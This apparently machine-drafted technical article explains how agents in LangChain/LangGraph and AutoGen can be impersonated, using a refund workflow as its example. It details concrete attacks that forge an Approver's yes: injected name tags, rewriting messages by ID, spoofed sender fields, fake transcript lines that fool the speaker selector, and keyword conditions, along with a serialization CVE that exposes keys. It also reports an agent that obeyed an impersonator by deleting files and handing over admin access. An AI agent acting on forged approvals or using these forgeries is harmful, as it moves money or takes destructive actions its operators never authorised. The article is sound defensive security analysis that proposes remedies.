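# Impersonation of AI agents in LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and Semantic Kernel

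## What identifies an agent, and what impersonation is

LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and Semantic Kernel are frameworks, software libraries that developers use to build AI agents. An agent here is a language model with instructions and tools, which a program runs in a loop. When the model outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, until the model outputs no more tool calls. The framework provides this loop and passes messages between agents when several share a task. The orchestrator, which can be ordinary code or another agent, decides which agent acts next.

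Impersonation means making a recipient attribute a message, task or request to an agent or person that did not send it. When agents hand work to one another, each acts on messages whose origin it cannot observe. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers on agent security, notes that connecting several agents creates a new channel for injected messages and impersonation.

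An online shop might handle refunds with three agents. The Planner reads the customer's complaint, looks up the order and writes a proposal. The Approver checks the proposal against the shop's refund policy and answers yes or no. The Payer has a tool that sends money through an outside payment service, and is instructed to use it only after the Approver says yes. An attacker can get a refund if the Payer mistakes some other message for the Approver's yes, without breaking into the payment service or persuading the Approver.

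### What a model receives

Each time the framework calls the Payer's model, it sends a list of messages. The model has no direct connection to the Approver, so that list is its only evidence of who wrote each message.

Every message has content, usually text, and a message role, which is a label for the kind of speaker. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) defines five roles: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for the author of the application, user for the end user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the output of programs. Instructions in system messages override those in developer messages, which override those in user messages. Assistant and tool messages carry no authority unless a higher-priority instruction grants it.

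None of the five roles stands for "another agent", so the framework has to give the Approver's answer one of the existing labels. If the framework labels the answer a user message, it ranks as an instruction and has the same label as anything the customer wrote (OpenAI describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data). If the framework labels it an assistant message, it looks like earlier output from the Payer's own model. If the framework uses the tool role, a model that follows OpenAI's ranking should treat the answer as information, not as an instruction.

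The application, rather than the model, sets each message's role. OpenAI allows developers to send "assistant" messages that no assistant generated. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the caller normally sends the full history with every request, and that the earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude. On recent Claude models, the caller can also insert a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the opening instructions. Developers have ordinary uses for these features, such as supplying an instruction only when it becomes relevant. But they also mean that the calling program composes the conversation history afresh each time, and the model provider does not vouch for it.

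Some interfaces add a name to the role. In OpenAI's *Chat Completions* interface, developer, system and user messages have a name field, while a tool message has the identifier of the tool call that it answers. LangChain describes its optional name field as a way to show which agent produced a message when several collaborate, and notes that some providers pass the name on to the model. Anthropic's examples have only a role and content. In *Clarification on missing name field in Responses API*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, Ignatiev reported that OpenAI's newer Responses interface had dropped the field, which had been useful for telling a Planner from an Executor or a Critic. Another user replied that typing a name in front of the text works, although the model will not fully rely on it because the user could have typed it.

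That reply is one developer's experience, not OpenAI's guidance, but there is good reason for the model to treat a name inside the text with caution, because the name is no more trustworthy than the rest of the text. For example, if a framework marks the Approver's answers by putting "Approver:" in front of them, a customer can write the same label in a complaint.

Role labels are also less reliable than they look. A model receives one stream of text divided into roles, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer the source of a passage more from how it sounds than from its label. They trace prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads takes over its behaviour, to this confusion. They studied roles, not agent names, but if a model can mistake a web page for its user, there is little reason to expect a name field to be more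 reliable.

### Four things called identity

People who build agent systems use the word "identity" for at least four things. The displayed name is the name or job title that other agents or their models see, such as "Approver". The routing address is the identifier that the framework's code uses to deliver a message or task, such as approver-1. The audit identifier, such as run 4471, goes into the logs so that somebody can trace an action afterwards. A credential is a secret or key that a party uses to prove who it is to another system. In the refund system, the most important credential is the key that the payment service checks before it moves money.

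Having one of these does not mean having the others. A complaint that contains the word "Approver" has only the displayed name. A component that registers itself at approver-1 receives the Approver's messages, but that alone does not give it the payment key. Anyone who can read the logs can copy "run 4471" into a new message, so its presence there proves nothing to the recipient. If the Planner's code can access the payment key, the Planner can order a payment that the service will accept as valid, even though the Approver never saw the case.

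*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a test in which an attacker on Discord changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The trick failed in the channel where the agent already knew the owner, because the agent compared the Discord user ID, which stays constant when a display name changes. The attacker then opened a new private channel, where the agent relied on the name and the tone of the conversation and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign admin access. The suggested partial fix is to write the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent has it in every channel. This is a single case study of one agent, and the person impersonated was a human owner. But the failure applies directly to the impersonation of agents, because an agent may rely on a display name even when a stable identifier is available.

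The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates these matters in a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which has separate questions on identification (how to tell which agent this is), authentication (how it proves that), authorization (what it may do) and auditing (how to trace what it did). In the draft, NIST describes a planned project to apply existing identity standards to agents and asks readers for advice on open points, including what would count as strong authentication for an agent. The project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. In late October, Booth (2026) continued a NIST blog series on agent identity with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

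A credential is the only one of the four built to resist forgery. The usual strong form is a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) states the basic guarantee that an attacker without the private key cannot produce a signature that passes the check.

*AI Identity* (2026) points out that a valid credential cannot prove that an agent is carrying out the wishes of the party it acts for. If injected text has taken over the Approver, its messages still carry valid signatures. A credential also doesn't show that only one copy of the agent exists. Someone who has copied the credential can present it at any step of a delegation chain, in which one agent hands a task, and often some authority, to the next. The receiver cannot tell the copy from the original. Special hardware that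 ties a credential to one running instance makes copying harder.

### Why agents in one process look alike from outside

The simplest way to run the refund system is as one process, a single running program with its own memory. All three agents are objects in that memory and reach the internet through the same machine. When one of them calls an outside service, the request usually carries a key that the program loaded at startup. Unless the developer adds an identifier, nothing in the request shows which agent caused it.

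API keys, the secrets that accompany each request, rarely identify an agent. According to Anthropic's API reference, a key authenticates the customer's account and belongs to a workspace. If the Planner, the Approver and the Payer all use Claude through one key, Anthropic can identify the customer from the key but not the agent. The payment service likewise receives the shop's key and pays without identifying the agent.

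In presenting its *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an open-source add-on that checks agents' actions against a policy, Microsoft points out that five agents might share a single API key, and that "an agent did it" is not a useful explanation after an incident. Agents also share credentials with other software. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* cites a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by the software company Postman, in which about three in ten organizations let agents use the same credentials as their other API clients. About four in ten had not worked out how credentials should work for agents.

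A shared key lets an attacker who impersonates an agent inside the system cause real spending outside it. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate privileges and someone tricks it into using them on another's behalf. The Payer can easily become one. The attacker never has the key, and the payment service receives a request from the expected customer.

Giving each agent its own key lets the outside service tell the agents apart, and lets the shop cancel one key without stopping the other agents. The security benefit is limited while all the keys are in the same memory, since any code running there may be able to read them.

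### Four attackers

The test for impersonation is whether the named sender actually sent the message. A bad refund doesn't always involve impersonation. If a customer invents a broken delivery and the Approver believes the claim, or if injected text persuades the Approver to say yes, the Payer is still right about who approved the payment. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for authenticating agents to one another, includes two cases under identity forgery: presenting a fake agent under a legitimate identity, and posing as an existing agent to an honest verifier.

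What an attacker can forge depends on what the attacker controls. The weakest attacker controls only text that an agent reads, such as a complaint, a web page or a note attached to an order. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the end user is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attacker supplies outside material that the agent processes. Indirect injections can look like legitimate agent instructions, the paper notes, which makes them hard to tell from normal traffic. In the refund system, the customer's text might imitate an approval, and the Planner might copy it into its summary for the Payer. This attacker cannot directly write to the sender field, the part of a message's metadata that identifies the agent that sent it, so the attack works only if the Payer's model accepts the text as evidence of approval.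 Researchers have studied this kind of attacker far more than the others. Hossain and colleagues classed 66% of the papers they reviewed as concerned with what comes in through an agent's inputs.

An attacker who controls one member agent can do more. The Planner may have been compromised by injected text, or the shop may have obtained it from an outside supplier. Either way, it sends messages through the framework's own channels, and the Payer has reason to expect messages from it. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* classifies a malicious agent impersonating a trusted peer as spoofing, and warns that agents may accept forged or replayed messages without validation. The Planner can claim in its text to be the Approver, but whether it can also send messages under the Approver's name depends on the framework. It can't if the framework stamps every message with the true sender.

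An attacker may also run code in the same process as the agents, through a tampered package or a plugin that a developer installed as a tool. Microsoft's threat model covers both routes. Suppose the Payer's code checks that a message's sender field reads "Approver" before it pays. The hostile code can create a message with that value, replace the checking function with one that always returns true, or edit the list of messages just before the model receives it. It can also skip the agents and call the payment tool directly. A better name check does not help, because the attacker can change the check in memory. Signing messages also fails if the private key is in that memory.

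Microsoft acknowledges this limit in *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which describes its toolkit as application-level middleware, not operating-system or hardware isolation, and recommends containers and network policies as a separate layer. A Microsoft post promoting the toolkit compares most agent frameworks to running every process as root, with an administrator's full powers. Some exaggeration is to be expected in a promotional post, but the comparison is about right for code inside the process. The remedy is to move the Payer and its key into a separate process, where code running beside the Planner cannot reach them.

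That move exposes the agents to the attacker with a machine on the network. This attacker has no access to the program's memory, but may be able to send a message to a port where the Payer listens, record a genuine approval and resend it, or answer at an address where the Planner expects the Approver. *AgentDID* assumes roughly this adversary, and also assumes that whoever creates the keys and issues the credentials does so honestly. Credentials are most useful here, because signed messages let the Payer reject a stranger's approval. The A2A protocol, through which agents from different frameworks exchange tasks, has each agent publish its name, address and authentication requirements in an Agent Card.

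### Six questions for a framework

How far each attacker gets depends on details that differ from one framework to another. Six questions bring them out.

1. Who sets an agent's name? A developer may fix it in the code, or the program may take it from a configuration file, a user or a model's output, and then whoever controls that source can choose "Approver".
2. Must the name be unique? If a framework accepts two agents called Approver, the name cannot tell them apart even when nobody is attacking.
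3. What does the model see? A framework can keep an accurate record of the sender and still give the Payer's model an unlabelled block of text under the user role.
4. Who fills the sender field? It is worth something if the framework writes it from its own knowledge of which agent is running, and much less if the sending code passes it in as an argument.
5. Which credential do the tools use? With one key for the whole program, an agent that can call the payment tool can spend the shop's money, whoever approved the payment.
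6. What survives a process boundary? To send a message to another process, the framework turns it into bytes, and the other side rebuilds it. The sender field may be lost on the way. If it arrives, it is only a claim until the receiver has a credential to check it against.

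## LangChain and LangGraph

LangChain, the company, publishes two libraries that developers usually use together. The first, also called LangChain, provides a common interface to models from different providers, message objects, tools, and a function called create_agent that combines them into an agent. The second, LangGraph, runs the agents. *langgraph 1.2.24*, LangChain's description of the Python package, calls LangGraph a low-level framework for long-running agents that keep state. LangChain explains that agents made with create_agent run on LangGraph, so developers who use that function depend on LangGraph even if they never write a graph.

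LangChain's *Graph API* guide describes three parts of a LangGraph application. The state is the data the whole application shares. Nodes are functions that read the state, do some work and return updates to it. Edges determine which node runs next. A node can hold a complete agent, a single model call or ordinary code with no model. In the refund system, the Planner, the Approver and the Payer could each be a node, with an edge that leads from the Approver to the Payer only after approval.

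### From agent name to node, message and tool

Suppose the developer makes the Approver with create_agent and gives it the optional name "approver". When the developer adds the agent to a larger graph, its node takes the same name, according to LangChain's *create_agent* reference. A node made from a plain function takes the function's name unless the developer supplies another, as LangChain's *add_node* examples show. Either way, the name normally comes from the developer's code, which customers and models can't change.

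LangGraph routes work by node name, which does not identify the code behind the node. When a paused run resumes, LangGraph looks up the next node by name in the developer's current compiled graph, so a new function registered as "approver" receives the work that was waiting for the old one.

An agent made with create_agent also writes its name into the name field of each of its model's messages. If the developer gave it no name, the field stays empty, which LangChain checks with a test reproduced in Supermodel's *test_agent_name_not_set_when_none()*. Developers who build a custom agent have to set the field themselves, according to LangChain's *with_agent_name* reference. The field is ordinary text on the message object, and a node called "planner" can return a message with the name "approver".

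In LangChain's supervisor library, one agent, the supervisor, delegates work to the others by calling handoff tools. By default, `create_supervisor` names each tool by putting "transfer_to_" in front of the agent's name, so the supervisor hands a case to the Approver by calling `transfer_to_approver`. The developer's code builds the list of tools before the run starts, so injected text can't add a false Approver to it, though it might cause the supervisor's model to call the wrong tool.

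LangChain's *LangGraph Supervisor* reference advises developers to choose simple, clear and unique names. The add_node reference does not specify what happens when two nodes in a graph have the same name. Even a strict check for duplicates there would protect only the name used for routing. Two agents in separate graphs can both be called "approver", and if one graph runs inside the other, both can add messages with that name to a shared history. A custom node with a different name can also add messages labelled "approver".

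### Names that the model can read

The supervisor's model may not receive an agent's name even when the name field is correct. By default, the supervisor library leaves the name in that field and relies on the model provider to use it. According to LangChain, only OpenAI does so for assistant messages, which carry the agents' answers, and OpenAI's newer Responses interface reportedly lacks the field. With another provider, the supervisor's model receives the Approver's answer as an assistant message without a name, just like its own earlier output. Developers can easily miss this because the printed message history shows "approver" in the right place.

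LangChain's workaround is an option called "inline", which writes the agent's name into the message text. It wraps the name in `<name>` tags and the agent's answer in `<content>` tags. This works with any provider, but it moves the name out of metadata, which only code can write, and into text that anyone can write.

In the source code of LangChain.js 1.5.0, the JavaScript version, the function that adds the tags joins the name and the answer into one string without first escaping the answer. Escaping would alter any tags already in the answer so that they could not be mistaken for the library's own. The function also clears the name field on the copy that goes to the model, which leaves the tags as the only evidence of who wrote the message.

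In the refund system, a customer could add text to a complaint that imitates the end of one tagged message and the start of another, this time from the Approver, approving the refund. The function tags only assistant messages, so it leaves the complaint, a user message, unchanged. But the Planner then quotes the complaint in its proposal, and the library wraps the whole proposal in the Planner's tags. The Payer's model receives what looks like two messages, one from the Planner and one from the Approver.

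The customer has changed the text the model reads, but the message history still holds a single message, with "planner" in its name field. If the Payer's code looks for a message whose name is "approver", it finds none and does not pay. If the developer has left the decision to the Payer's model, the model has to infer from the text alone that the apparent second message is part of a quotation.

The code that handles the model's answer makes the problem worse. Models sometimes copy the tagged format, so a second function removes the tags from their answers. It searches for a name tag and a content tag, keeps only the text inside the content tags, and copies the name into the message's name field. If the Planner's model quotes the customer's tags and adds none of its own, the customer's words replace the Planner's entire answer, and the name field in the message's metadata now reads "approver".

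createAgent, the JavaScript counterpart of create_agent, sets an agent's name automatically. This corrects the name field if it happens after the tags are removed, but it does not restore the lost part of the answer. A custom agent has neither protection unless its developer adds one. Such an attack also requires the model to copy the tags exactly, so it would not work every time. The remedy is to escape or remove these tags in any outside content before an agent reads it, and to reset the name from the program's own data after the model answers.

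### Who can write to the shared state

LangGraph divides the state into named slots called channels. One channel usually holds the conversation as a list of messages. According to LangChain, every node may update every channel, even one that the node doesn't list as part of its input. Developers can create private channels for internal data, which limit what enters and leaves the graph but don't restrict which of its nodes can write.

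When a node returns an update, a function called a reducer merges it into the channel. The usual reducer for messages is LangChain's *add_messages*. It takes the existing list, the new messages and an optional format setting, but no argument for the node that sent the messages, so it cannot compare a message's name field with its real origin. It adds a message to the end of the list unless an existing message has the same ID, in which case it replaces the existing one. This is useful when a person corrects an agent's draft. In LangGraph.js 1.4.1, LangChain also provides a marker that discards every earlier message.

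Hostile code in the Planner's node can use these functions to forge an approval in two ways. The code can add a new message with the name "approver". If the Approver has already refused, the code can instead return a yes with the refusal's ID, which replaces the refusal in the history. The Payer's name check would accept either message.

A developer can store the decision in its own channel, such as refund_approved, instead of in the conversation. A customer then can't forge an approval by writing one into a complaint, because the text of a complaint doesn't set a channel. The Planner's node still can forge one, because any node can write to refund_approved and most channels keep the last value written.

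The name field is worth checking when the attacker controls only the Planner's model and not its code. A model can produce text and tool calls, which create_agent puts into a message under the agent's real name. Leaving aside the inline tags, a model taken over by injected text can claim to be the Approver but can't put that claim into the name field. An agent that the shop obtained from an outside supplier and added as a node runs the supplier's code, so it can return any message the supplier chooses, under any name.

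Tools can blur this distinction. LangChain lets a tool update the state directly by returning an object called a Command. If one of the Planner's tools copies the model's arguments into the state, the model can make some changes that otherwise only the code could make. For instance, a tool for recording the outcome of a case might let the Planner's model set refund_approved.

A node can also return a Command that determines which node runs next, so the Planner's code could send a case straight to the Payer. Developers can list a node's destinations when they add it to the graph, but LangChain warns in the add_node reference that this list affects only how the graph is drawn, not how it executes. A diagram may therefore show every path to the Payer running through the Approver even when the program can bypass the Approver.

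### What the next agent receives

Even when the state holds an accurate history, the next agent may see only part of it. LangChain's documentation of August 2025 includes example code for a handoff tool. The calling agent's model writes a description of the task, and the tool passes it to the next agent as a message with the user role and no name. The next agent receives nothing else from the conversation.

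If the Planner handed a case to the Payer with this tool, the Payer's model would receive what looks like an instruction from a user. The message might include a claim that the Approver had agreed, and the Payer would not have the Approver's own answer to check it against. This could go wrong without anyone forging a name field, because the handoff removes the sender's name and raises the message's authority.

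In its current guide to handoffs, LangChain tells developers to decide explicitly which messages pass from one agent to another. It warns of malformed histories and too much context, but this choice also determines whether the recipient can tell who approved what. The Payer needs at least the Approver's original message, with its name field intact, and code that reads the field.

LangChain no longer actively maintains the supervisor library. It recommends that developers instead use a main agent that calls the other agents, or "subagents", as tools. The developer wraps each subagent in a tool function. For example, the Payer might have a tool called ask_approver, which runs the Approver and returns its answer.

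This arrangement gives the Payer better evidence. The answer comes back as a tool message with the identifier of the call that the Payer's model made, and the framework, not the Planner, runs the function behind the tool. A sentence in the Planner's proposal has neither the tool role nor a matching identifier. LangGraph raises an error if a tool returns a Command for the current graph without a message that matches the call, but it does not check who wrote the history, so hostile node code could still write a tool message with the right identifier into the state.

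The Payer also decides what to ask the Approver. If the Planner has misled the Payer about the case, the Approver may give genuine approval based on a false description. The tool function can avoid this by fetching the order and the complaint itself, so that the Approver judges them directly instead of relying on another agent's summary.

### Keys and users

LangChain's examples read model keys from environment variables, which are settings the operating system gives a program when it starts. The example for Google's Gemini looks for the Google key in one of these variables and asks the developer to type the key if it is missing. If the shop also keeps the payment key in an environment variable, the Planner's code can read it as easily as the Payer's can, regardless of the graph's structure.

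LangChain offers Agent Server for graphs that serve users over a network. It is part of the LangSmith platform and has an endpoint for the A2A protocol. On LangSmith, each request must include a LangSmith API key by default. According to LangChain, a self-hosted server has no default authentication, and the developer has to add it. Until then, anyone who can reach the server can start a run and supply its opening messages.

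The sender can give those messages a false role. LangGraph's message reducers convert plain data into message objects, and add_messages turns a pair of "assistant" and some text into an assistant message. The stranger could therefore start the run with an answer that no agent gave. Requiring a login does not prevent this by itself, because a logged-in customer can do the same if the shop's web application forwards whatever message data the browser sends. The application should accept only text from the browser and add the user role itself.

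According to LangChain, its server by default identifies only the owner of the API key, who is usually the developer. To identify individual users, the developer writes an authentication handler, a function that checks the credentials on every request and returns at least an identity. The handler can also return tokens that let the agents act for the user in other systems. Developers who run the open-source library inside a different server have to build the equivalent themselves.

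LangChain passes the handler's result to the graph and all its nodes as langgraph_auth_user. If the handler returns a token for ordering refunds, both the Planner and the Payer receive it. LangChain recommends fetching users' credentials from a secure secret store and advises against putting secrets in the graph state. In the refund system, only the payment tool's code should fetch such a token, but if everything runs in a single process, hostile code can ignore this convention.

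A second set of handlers decides what each user may do with the server's resources, such as conversation threads and scheduled jobs. The server runs only the most specific handler that matches a request. If a developer has a general rule that users may open only their own threads and then adds a handler for reading threads, the new handler has to repeat the ownership check. These rules stop users from accessing each other's resources, but they don't restrict what one node can do to another inside a run.

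Tools receive the user's identity through ToolRuntime, an object that LangChain hides from the model. If the order lookup takes a customer ID as an ordinary argument, the model fills it in, so a complaint could cause the Planner to look up another customer's order. The model cannot set the ID if the tool reads it from the runtime context instead. The application supplies this context at the start of the run, and it does not change during the run.

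On Agent Server, with langgraph 1.1.5 or later, a tool can also read the authenticated user from the `server_info` field. This field is empty when the tool runs elsewhere, such as in local testing. A payment tool should then refuse to act rather than fall back on a name from the conversation.

The runtime also supplies identifiers for the thread, run, assistant and graph, which are useful for logs. But the Planner and the Payer work in the same thread and graph, for the same user, so a payment tool that checks only those values can identify the case's customer but not the agent that made the call. The simplest protection is to give the payment tool only to the Payer. This stops the Planner's model from calling it, but hostile code in the Planner's node still could.

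### The serialization flaw CVE-2025-68664

In December 2025, LangChain's maintainers disclosed a flaw in serialization, the conversion of objects into text or bytes for storage or transfer. The flaw allowed ordinary data to be mistaken for one of the framework's own objects. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) entry lists its severity as 9.3, in the critical range.

The fault was in langchain-core, the package that holds LangChain's basic objects. LangChain marks these objects with the key "lc" when it serializes them. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) record, the functions dumps and dumpd did not escape ordinary dictionaries that contained the same key. If an attacker got such a dictionary into the data, the loading function treated it as a genuine LangChain object once the program had saved and reloaded it.

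BeyondMachines' *Critical LangChain serialization flaw enables secret extraction and arbitrary code execution* reports that attackers could extract environment variables and potentially run their own code. LangChain applications commonly keep their keys in environment variables, so an attacker who extracted the payment key could make payments without impersonating the Approver.

The serialization flaw and the weakness in the inline name tags have similar causes. In both cases, LangChain marked its own structure with a label that outside data could also contain, and did not escape the data. The patch for the serialization flaw adds the escaping. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-68664* entry explains that the patched functions wrap any plain dictionary containing the "lc" key in a special marker. The loading function removes the marker and returns the contents as plain data. Only dictionaries that came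 from LangChain's own objects are still treated as objects.

The flaw affects langchain-core versions before 0.3.81, and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5, according to AhnLab's *LangChain Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-68664)*. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 contain the fix. The langchain and langgraph packages have their own version numbers, so developers should check the version of langchain-core itself.

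## AutoGen

Agents in AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft Research, send each other messages instead of writing to a shared state as they do in LangGraph, so each message is a natural place to record its sender. AutoGen records the sender in two forms because it has two layers.

The lower layer, Core, delivers messages through a component called the runtime. An agent in Core can be any code that handles messages, with or without a language model. The upper layer, AgentChat, provides ready-made agents and teams that run on Core. The community now maintains AutoGen, and Microsoft directs new projects to AutoGen's successor, Microsoft Agent Framework.

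### Addresses in Core

An agent's address in Core, called its AgentId, consists of a type and a key. The type refers to a factory function that creates agents of that type, and the key identifies one instance, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identity and Lifecycle*. The refund shop could register the type "approver" once and use order numbers as keys, so approver/order_1001 and approver/order_1002 would be separate Approvers.

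Developers normally write agent types into their code, while keys come from the data the application handles. Microsoft's FAQ gives the example of a key that corresponds to a user. The runtime creates the agent instance the first time it delivers a message to a key.

Customers who can choose the order number in a request can choose which Approver instance receives it. They can't create a new agent type this way, but the Payer still has to check the sender's whole address. If it accepts an approval from any sender of type "approver", a genuine approval for one order can release the money for another.

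Microsoft permits only letters, digits and underscores in types and keys, and neither can start with a digit. Separate AutoGen documentation hosted by Mintlify lists a pattern for types that also allows hyphens and dots. Each type must be unique within a runtime. The registration function in Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_core._single_threaded_agent_runtime*, the standard runtime for a single process, raises an error if the type already exists. If a hostile package registered "approver" before the shop's code did, it would receive the Approver's messages, but the shop's registration would then fail with a visible error.

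Agents can also broadcast a message to a topic, and the runtime delivers it to every agent with a matching subscription. A topic has a type and a source. Microsoft's *autogen_core* reference defines the source as the context in which an event happened, which in the refund system might be the order number. Despite its name, the source doesn't identify the sender. The runtime has no list of who may publish to which topic, so a message on a topic called "approvals" could come from any agent.

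### Names in AgentChat

Every message in AgentChat has a source field that holds its author's name. If the developer starts a team with plain text, AutoGen sets the source of that first message to "user". The standard AssistantAgent uses its own name as the source of its messages.

Agent names must be unique within a team, and Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* reference lists an error for duplicates, but two teams can each have an agent called "approver". Since version 0.4.9, AutoGen has saved each agent's state under its name instead of its AgentId, so that developers can move the state between teams. A program that loads a saved state can therefore give one team's approver the state of another's. Anyone who can edit the saved file may also be able to change what an agent remembers.

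Whoever constructs a message can set its source field. A team's run function accepts message objects as well as plain text. If the shop's web application forwards message objects from the browser, a customer can submit one with the source "approver". As with LangChain's server, the application should accept only text from the browser.

A custom agent can also return a message with another agent's name as its source. The teams reference describes a check for duplicate names, but not one that compares a message's source with the agent that produced it.

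Developers using AutoGen Core can run into the same problem. An example in Microsoft's *Message and Communication* guide uses a message's own source field to choose which function handles it. This works for sorting messages from cooperative agents, but it does not establish who sent them. The matching function also receives the message's context, which contains a separate sender field that the runtime passes along.

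### The sender field

Whether the sender field is reliable depends on how the message entered the runtime. An agent's own send_message method has no sender argument, and AutoGen fills in the agent's address. If every message were sent with this method, the Payer could rely on the field.

But the runtime's send_message and broadcast methods let the caller supply the sender. AutoGen's AgentProxy, an object that stands in for another agent, has a send method that requires the caller to name a sender. According to Microsoft, the .NET runtime also takes the sender from the caller.

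An agent's code can easily reach these methods, because every agent built on AutoGen's base class has its runtime as a property. The Planner's code can call the runtime directly, address a message to the Payer and give the Approver's address as the sender.

Nothing in the source code of AutoGen's single-process runtime prevents one agent from impersonating another. When the runtime receives a direct message, it checks that the recipient's type exists, then copies the sender's address into the context that the recipient gets. It doesn't look the sender up, so the address doesn't have to belong to a registered agent.

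For broadcasts, the runtime looks up the sender, but only to write its name in the log. The lookup fails with an error if the agent type is invented, but the name of the real Approver passes. If the Approver has no instance with the given key yet, the lookup creates one.

When the AutoGen runtime delivers a broadcast, it skips the sender so that agents don't receive their own messages. But it relies on the caller to name the sender, so a forged approval reaches every subscriber except the Approver named as its sender, the only agent that could recognise the message as false.

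The runtime also writes the caller's value into its message events, which developers use for logging. An investigator who relied on these events would conclude that the Approver had sent the message.

As with LangChain's name field, attackers who control only text or the Planner's model cannot directly exploit the sender argument, because the Planner still sends its output under its own address. This protection disappears if the developer gives the model a tool that accepts a sender as an argument or a tool that runs model-written code inside the process.

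The sender argument is most useful to a supplier whose agent the shop has added to its system. The supplier's code can name any sender through a documented method. A hostile package elsewhere in the process can do the same if it gets access to the runtime. It could also use the runtime method that returns the underlying agent object to obtain the Payer, then call the Payer's message handler with a context it made up. Microsoft tells developers that only the runtime should call this handler, but Python does not enforce this. The package could also use another runtime method to load a new state into an agent.

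AutoGen lets developers install intervention handlers, functions that can inspect, change or drop a message before delivery. The shop could use one to drop any approval whose sender is not the Approver. This would stop the Planner from sending an approval under its own address, but the handler receives the same sender value as the recipient, so it can't detect a false one. A handler can also change a message without changing its sender, so developers should be careful about installing handlers from outside packages.

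The Payer gets better evidence if it asks the Approver directly. When an agent sends a direct message, it can wait for the recipient's answer. The runtime delivers the question to approver/order_1001, takes the result from that agent's handler and returns it to the waiting call. The runtime sets the reply's sender to the address where it delivered the question, so no caller can choose it. An unrequested approval from the Planner cannot arrive as the answer, whatever sender it names. Hostile code that alters the runtime in memory can still defeat this protection.

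### How a group chat picks the next speaker

The agents in an AgentChat team share a conversation. In the simplest team, they take turns in a fixed order, while in a SelectorGroupChat a language model chooses which agent speaks next.

According to Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* guide, the team gives the selector's model the agents' names and descriptions, along with the conversation so far. The model returns an agent's name, the team prompts that agent to respond, and the other agents receive the response. The team then checks whether the conversation should end and, if not, repeats the process.

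By default, the team excludes the last speaker from the candidates. If the model fails to choose an agent in three attempts, the team falls back on the last speaker, or on the first agent in the developer's list if nobody has spoken. Putting the Payer first in that list would be unwise, because it could then get the first turn without the model choosing it.

The selector's model thus decides from a plain transcript whether the Approver gets a turn before the Payer. AutoGen writes each message as the agent's name, a colon and the text, and puts a blank line between messages. The names come from the source fields, but in the transcript they are ordinary text, and Microsoft describes no escaping that would distinguish them from the same characters inside a message.

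Suppose a customer's complaint contains a blank line, then the word "approver", a colon and a sentence that approves the refund. The complaint is the team's opening task, so it enters the transcript without any agent having to repeat it. The message history contains one message, with the source "user", but it looks like two to the selector's model, a complaint from the user and an approval from the Approver. If the Planner quotes the complaint in its proposal, the false approval appears again, this time where the real one would be. The Payer is then the obvious next speaker, and the real Approver never gets a turn.

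LangChain's inline name tags have a similar weakness, but developers have to turn them on, whereas AutoGen's selector receives the plain transcript by default.

Even Microsoft's example produces ambiguous transcripts. It instructs a planning agent to assign work by writing an agent's name, a colon and the task, which is almost the format AutoGen uses for messages. In the sample run, the planner's first message includes four such lines, three for the web search agent and one for the data analyst. Only the list numbers and the lack of blank lines distinguish them from messages by those agents. The selector still worked, and the run finished correctly. But a model can't reliably tell who wrote what when "WebSearchAgent:" introduces an order to that agent in one place and the agent's own words in another.

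The transcript's message role may add to the problem. GitHub's *SelectorGroupChat leveraging Ollama model does not select speaker*, a discussion of AutoGen 0.4.5, includes code that sends the selector's instructions and the transcript together as one system message, so the customer's words reach the model under a role that takes priority over user messages. One participant proposed moving only the transcript to a user message so that Llama models would return a usable answer. This would also give the customer's text less authority, but it would not make the names in the transcript more reliable.

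After the selector wrongly picks the Payer, the Payer's model must still treat the payment as approved by the Approver, though it reads the same misleading text as the selector. If the developer told the Payer to pay whenever its turn comes, assuming the Approver always goes first, the selector's mistake is enough to trigger the payment.

Developers can avoid relying on the transcript by writing a selector function, which receives the message objects and returns the next speaker's name. The shop's function could choose the Payer only if the last message has the source "approver" and its text is exactly the agreed word for yes. Text in a customer's complaint cannot change the source of the message that quotes it, although code that constructs its own messages still can.

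If a selector function returns nothing, the model chooses the agent, so the function has to name an agent in every case, including unexpected ones. AutoGen also omits the function when a developer exports the team's configuration, so a team rebuilt from the export goes back to selection by the model unless someone adds the function again.

GraphFlow, an experimental type of team, gives the developer more control over the order. The developer defines a graph of which agent can follow which, so the only path to the Payer can run through the Approver. A connection can have a condition, which the teams reference describes as a string that must appear in the last agent's message. Microsoft's example uses the words APPROVE and REJECT.

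Searching a message for a word does not distinguish a decision from a quotation. If the Approver refuses a refund and quotes a customer's complaint that contains "APPROVE", the Approver's genuine message satisfies the condition for moving on to the Payer because of a word the customer wrote.

The selector guide's rule for ending a conversation has the same flaw. According to the guide, the run ends when the planning agent sends "TERMINATE", but the example's code checks only for the word, so any agent that repeats it ends the run. It would be safer for the Approver to return its decision in a separate field, which code can compare with the expected value.

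In Microsoft's selector example, all three agents and the selector use the same model client, so they share one key. Tools are assigned to individual agents, so the shop can give the payment tool to the Payer alone, but this restriction has the same limits as in LangGraph.

### Agents in separate processes

Microsoft's *Distributed Agent Runtime* guide explains an experimental AutoGen feature that developers can use to move the Payer and its key to a separate process. A central host program passes messages between workers, each of which runs one or more agents.

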